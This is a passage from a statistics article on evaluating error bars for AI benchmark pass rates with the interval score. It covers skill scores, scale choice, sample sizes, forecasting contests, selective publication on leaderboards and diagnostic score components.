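Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying rule is proper. The reference's score is worse when the outcome is unusual, so dividing by it gives unusual outcomes less weight. If a forecaster gets a skill score for a single normally distributed outcome, and the reference is the correct 95% interval, we calculate that her best report would extend only 1.74 standard deviations on each side, which gives 92% coverage.

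This matters less with many forecasts, because any one outcome has little effect on the reference's average. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the benefit of hedging against one common skill score becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. An evaluator can avoid the problem entirely by subtracting the reference's score instead of dividing by it. She can also multiply each score by the square root of the number of questions, which she knows in advance and which doesn't depend on the interval.

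Dividing the interval score by the interval's own width would be a serious mistake. Every interval that contained the outcome would score exactly 1, the best possible result, so a bar from 0 to 100 would always score 1.

### Which benchmarks dominate the average

Even if everyone scores the same benchmarks, smaller benchmarks count more in the average. Halving the width of a correct interval adds 4.2 standard errors to its expected score. At a pass rate of 80%, that is 38 points on a benchmark of 20 questions but 3.8 points on one of 2,000. A method could therefore do badly on all the large benchmarks and still win by doing well on a few tiny ones.

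Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, describe the same problem for popular rules that score full distributions. Averaging the scores from these rules gives more weight to the most uncertain observations, which can produce unintuitive rankings. Bolin and Wallin propose a proper scoring rule that avoids this uneven weighting.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams submitted forecasts as sets of intervals at several levels. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) explains how to score them. A common choice was the weighted interval score, a weighted average of the interval scores at all levels and the error of the median. Scores were by far the largest for large countries and epidemic peaks, which Bracher and colleagues considered desirable because it directs attention to the situations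 that matter most for public health.

*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) recommended also scoring the logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes. It compared the two scales on forecasts of cases and deaths from seven models in 32 European locations over 92 weeks. The scales mostly ranked the models in the same order for a single forecast, but the rankings by average score differed considerably. Overshooting after a peak worsened scores most on the original scale, while missing the start of a new wave counted for more on the logarithmic scale. The forecast that combined several models came first on both.

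Taking the logarithm of the score, rather than of the forecasts and outcomes, would make the rule improper. In one example from Bosse and colleagues, a forecaster scored better by understating the spread of her distribution by 10%.

The log-odds (logit) scale is a natural alternative to percentage points for pass rates. It takes the logarithm of the pass rate divided by the failure rate, which stretches the regions near 0% and 100%. The arcsine scale from the fourth section is another alternative. The table shows the standard error on each scale for benchmarks of 400 independent questions. A correct interval's expected score is proportional to this standard error, so the columns also show how much each benchmark counts in an average.

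| True pass rate | Percentage points | Log-odds | Arcsine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 0.13 | 0.025 |
| 98% | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.025 |

In percentage points, the benchmark with a 50% pass rate counts 3.6 times as much as the one with 98%. On the log-odds scale, the 98% benchmark counts 3.6 times as much, and on the arcsine scale the two count equally. The interval score is proper on all three scales, so the choice between them has to rest on something else. Someone who cares about rare failures might prefer log-odds, and should choose the scale before seeing which method scores better on it.

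Perfect results cause the same problem for log-odds as for the logarithm of the failure rate. The Wilson interval for a perfect result ends at 100%, so its score would be infinite. Bosse and colleagues had a similar problem in weeks with no deaths, so they added 1 to every count before taking logarithms. The size of this constant affects the ranking, because a smaller constant gives more weight to small counts. With a constant of 0.001, the smallest countries dominated the average.

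None of these scales corrects for the number of questions, so a benchmark of 100 questions counts ten times as much as one of 10,000 with the same pass rate, unless the evaluator also multiplies by the square root of the number of questions.

### How many scored intervals a comparison needs

Suppose a researcher wants to show that correct 95% intervals score better than intervals half as wide. She scores both on many independent outcomes, each normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The short interval is 1.96σ narrower, which improves its score by that amount on every outcome. But when an outcome lies more than 0.98σ from the centre, the short interval misses it and is penalised by 40 times the distance from the outcome to the nearer endpoint. The correct interval is penalised at the same rate only when the outcome lies more than 1.96σ from the centre. The short interval can therefore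 score up to 37.2σ worse on a single outcome.

The short interval scores better for 70% of outcomes. On average, though, its score is 4.21σ worse, and the standard deviation of this difference is 11.57σ. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the average difference must be 1.645 + 0.842 standard errors above zero. The number of outcomes she needs is therefore

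n = [(1.645 + 0.842) × 11.57/4.21]² ≈ 47.

This applies to a large error in width. She would need about 180 outcomes to show that prediction intervals score better than the usual confidence intervals when both are scored against runs on the same number of fresh questions.

A coverage check, which tests whether the faulty intervals have 95% coverage, can find some faults with fewer intervals. The table gives the number of independent intervals needed for an 80% chance of detecting each fault, at the same error rate.

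| Fault | Comparing scores with correct intervals | Checking coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Half the right width | 47 | 12 |
| Double the right width | about 13 | 59 |

Intervals half as wide as they should be miss a third of the time, which a coverage check soon detects. Intervals twice as wide as they should be almost never miss, but correct intervals seldom miss either, so a coverage check needs a long run without misses to tell them apart. The interval score penalizes the extra width on every result. The figure of 13 is rough because the normal approximation is poor for so few cases. With a few dozen results, it makes sense to look at both coverage and the interval score.

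All these figures assume independent outcomes. If ten models take the same benchmark, an unusually easy set of questions raises all their scores, and their intervals tend to miss together. If the differences in interval score have a correlation of 0.3 between models, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The researcher then needs about 174 intervals instead of 47, and adding benchmarks would help her more than adding models because models that share a benchmark also share its errors.

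### When only the best score wins

A proper rule gives an evaluator a reason to be honest if she wants the best expected score, but in a contest she wants to beat the other evaluators. Two evaluators who have the same beliefs and report their honest 95% intervals for one outcome will tie. If one of them trims a tiny amount from each end, she wins whenever the outcome lies inside her interval, which is about 95% of the time, so her rival then has a reason to trim a little more.

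*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2017 forecasting contest on college basketball games, hosted by the company Kaggle. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, said that he had modelled his competitors' submissions as well as the games. He then looked for the entry with the best chance of a prize. Witkowski and colleagues prove that if a contest picks its winner by a fixed rule, without chance, honest forecasting cannot always be strictly the best strategy.

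Large distortions rarely win a contest with many outcomes. Intervals half as wide as the honest ones beat them 70% of the time with one outcome, but less than 1% of the time with 47 independent outcomes. Slightly trimmed intervals can still win. With ten outcomes, they beat the honest ones if all ten outcomes fall inside them, which happens 60% of the time, but such trimming does little harm to readers.

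Witkowski and colleagues propose a lottery that restores the incentive to report honestly. Each of n contestants starts with a 1/n chance of winning. After the outcome is known, the organiser rescales everyone's score to run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Each contestant's chance then changes by 1/n times the difference between her score and the average of the others' scores. Her chance rises in proportion to her own score, so she maximises it by reporting what she believes. If there are many independent outcomes, the organiser can hold a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries.

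The method requires a score with a known limit. For pass rates, the interval score at the 95% level can't exceed 4,000 points, which is the score of an interval from 100 to 100 when the outcome is 0. But typical scores are so far below this limit that the lottery would hardly distinguish between contestants. On a benchmark with a standard error of 4 points, a correct interval beats one with half the right width by 17 points on average. The evaluator who gave the correct interval would win a lottery between the two 50.2% of the time. With one lottery per outcome, we calculate that she would need about 40,000 outcomes for an 80% chance of winning the prize. A tighter limit on the possible pass rates would reduce this number, but probably not enough to make the method practical.

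For benchmark error bars, a simpler approach is for contestants to submit a method as code, which an organiser then applies to results the contestants haven't seen. They could still design the method to win, but they couldn't adjust individual intervals, and the organiser could use enough benchmarks that large distortions wouldn't help.

### Selective publication

The score is reliable only if evaluators report every interval and every outcome. If an evaluator leaves out the comparisons where her interval missed, the remaining scores are just widths, and the narrowest bars look best. Even a few omissions can matter. Bosse and colleagues removed less than 0.2% of each model's forecasts as obvious errors because they had an excessive influence on the averages. They did this to illustrate the effect of the scale, and say that an ordinary evaluation should keep such forecasts.

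Developers can also choose which model's score to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena (now Arena) let a small group of providers test several models privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In the paper's simulations, testing ten variants raised the highest rating by about 100 points. The error bar on Gemini 2.5 Pro's Arena rating in the previous section was only 13 points wide.

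The inflation depends on how similar the variants' errors are. If a developer tests ten equally good variants with independent errors, the best observed score is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, or 6.2 points in the running example with 100 questions. The usual 95% interval around that score contains the true score only 78% of the time. But variants of one model tend to fail the same questions, which reduces the inflation.

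Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured this similarity in a family of fine-tuned models. The correlation between the variants' scores on a combination of two benchmarks was 0.46 when they treated individual questions as random draws, and 0.92 when they treated whole MMLU subjects as random draws. In the running example, the inflation would be 4.5 points with the first correlation and 1.7 points with the second.

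Outsiders know neither the correlation nor the number of variants, so Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden variants there could be, given a minimum correlation between them, before a published lead stops being statistically significant. Their reference point is 27, the number of Llama 4 variants that Meta tested privately before one release. They also examined 394 leads of one model over the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Only three were statistically significant, even before adjusting for hidden variants.

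A leaderboard causes a milder version of the problem even if everyone publishes everything, because the model in first place is likely to have been lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates this effect by repeatedly ranking the models on random sets of tasks. It measures how far the winner's score on each set exceeds that model's score on all tasks, then rescales the result to the size of the full benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, the method lowers the two leaders' tied score from 79.2% to 78.3%. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

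They checked the method by ranking models on half of the tasks and measuring their scores on the other half. The correction reduced the average error for the top model from 2.38 to 0.73 points. Small corrections can matter when the scores on a leaderboard are close. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points.

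An evaluator who plans to score her intervals should therefore list the models, benchmarks and later results in advance. If she scores only the interval for the top-scoring model, she should expect it to be too high, even if her formula for the standard error is correct.

### What the parts of a score can diagnose

Bosse's software reports the score's width, overprediction and underprediction parts separately, which can help to distinguish these faults. The table gives the expected value of each part, in standard errors, for 95% intervals, assuming that errors are normally distributed and that the intervals are scored against the true pass rate.

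| Error bar | Width | Overprediction | Underprediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.92 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 4.68 |
| Half the right width | 1.96 | 3.46 | 3.46 | 8.88 |
| Double the right width | 7.84 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 7.84 |
| Right width, but only for the best of ten equal variants | 3.92 | 3.56 | under 0.01 | 7.48 |

For correct intervals, width makes up 84% of the expected score. If width makes up much less, and the penalties are about equal on both sides, the intervals are probably too narrow, perhaps because the evaluator ignored clusters. If width makes up nearly all of the score over many results, the intervals are probably too wide. The last two rows have similar totals, but the intervals in the third row should be narrower, while those in the last row should be lower.

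Bosse and colleagues used the split to explain why some models changed rank on the logarithmic scale. One model had often predicted far too many cases, and overprediction made up a smaller share of its score on that scale. A simple baseline model moved down because its intervals often reached zero, which made them extremely wide on a logarithmic scale.

The split can't show why misses are one-sided. Overprediction on new questions could come from selecting the best variant, from training on the old questions, or from the new questions being harder. It could also be chance. If three independent intervals miss and both sides are equally likely, all three misses fall on the same side a quarter of the time. It takes six misses, all on the same side, to bring that probability below 5%, and correct 95% intervals produce an average of six misses in 120 results.
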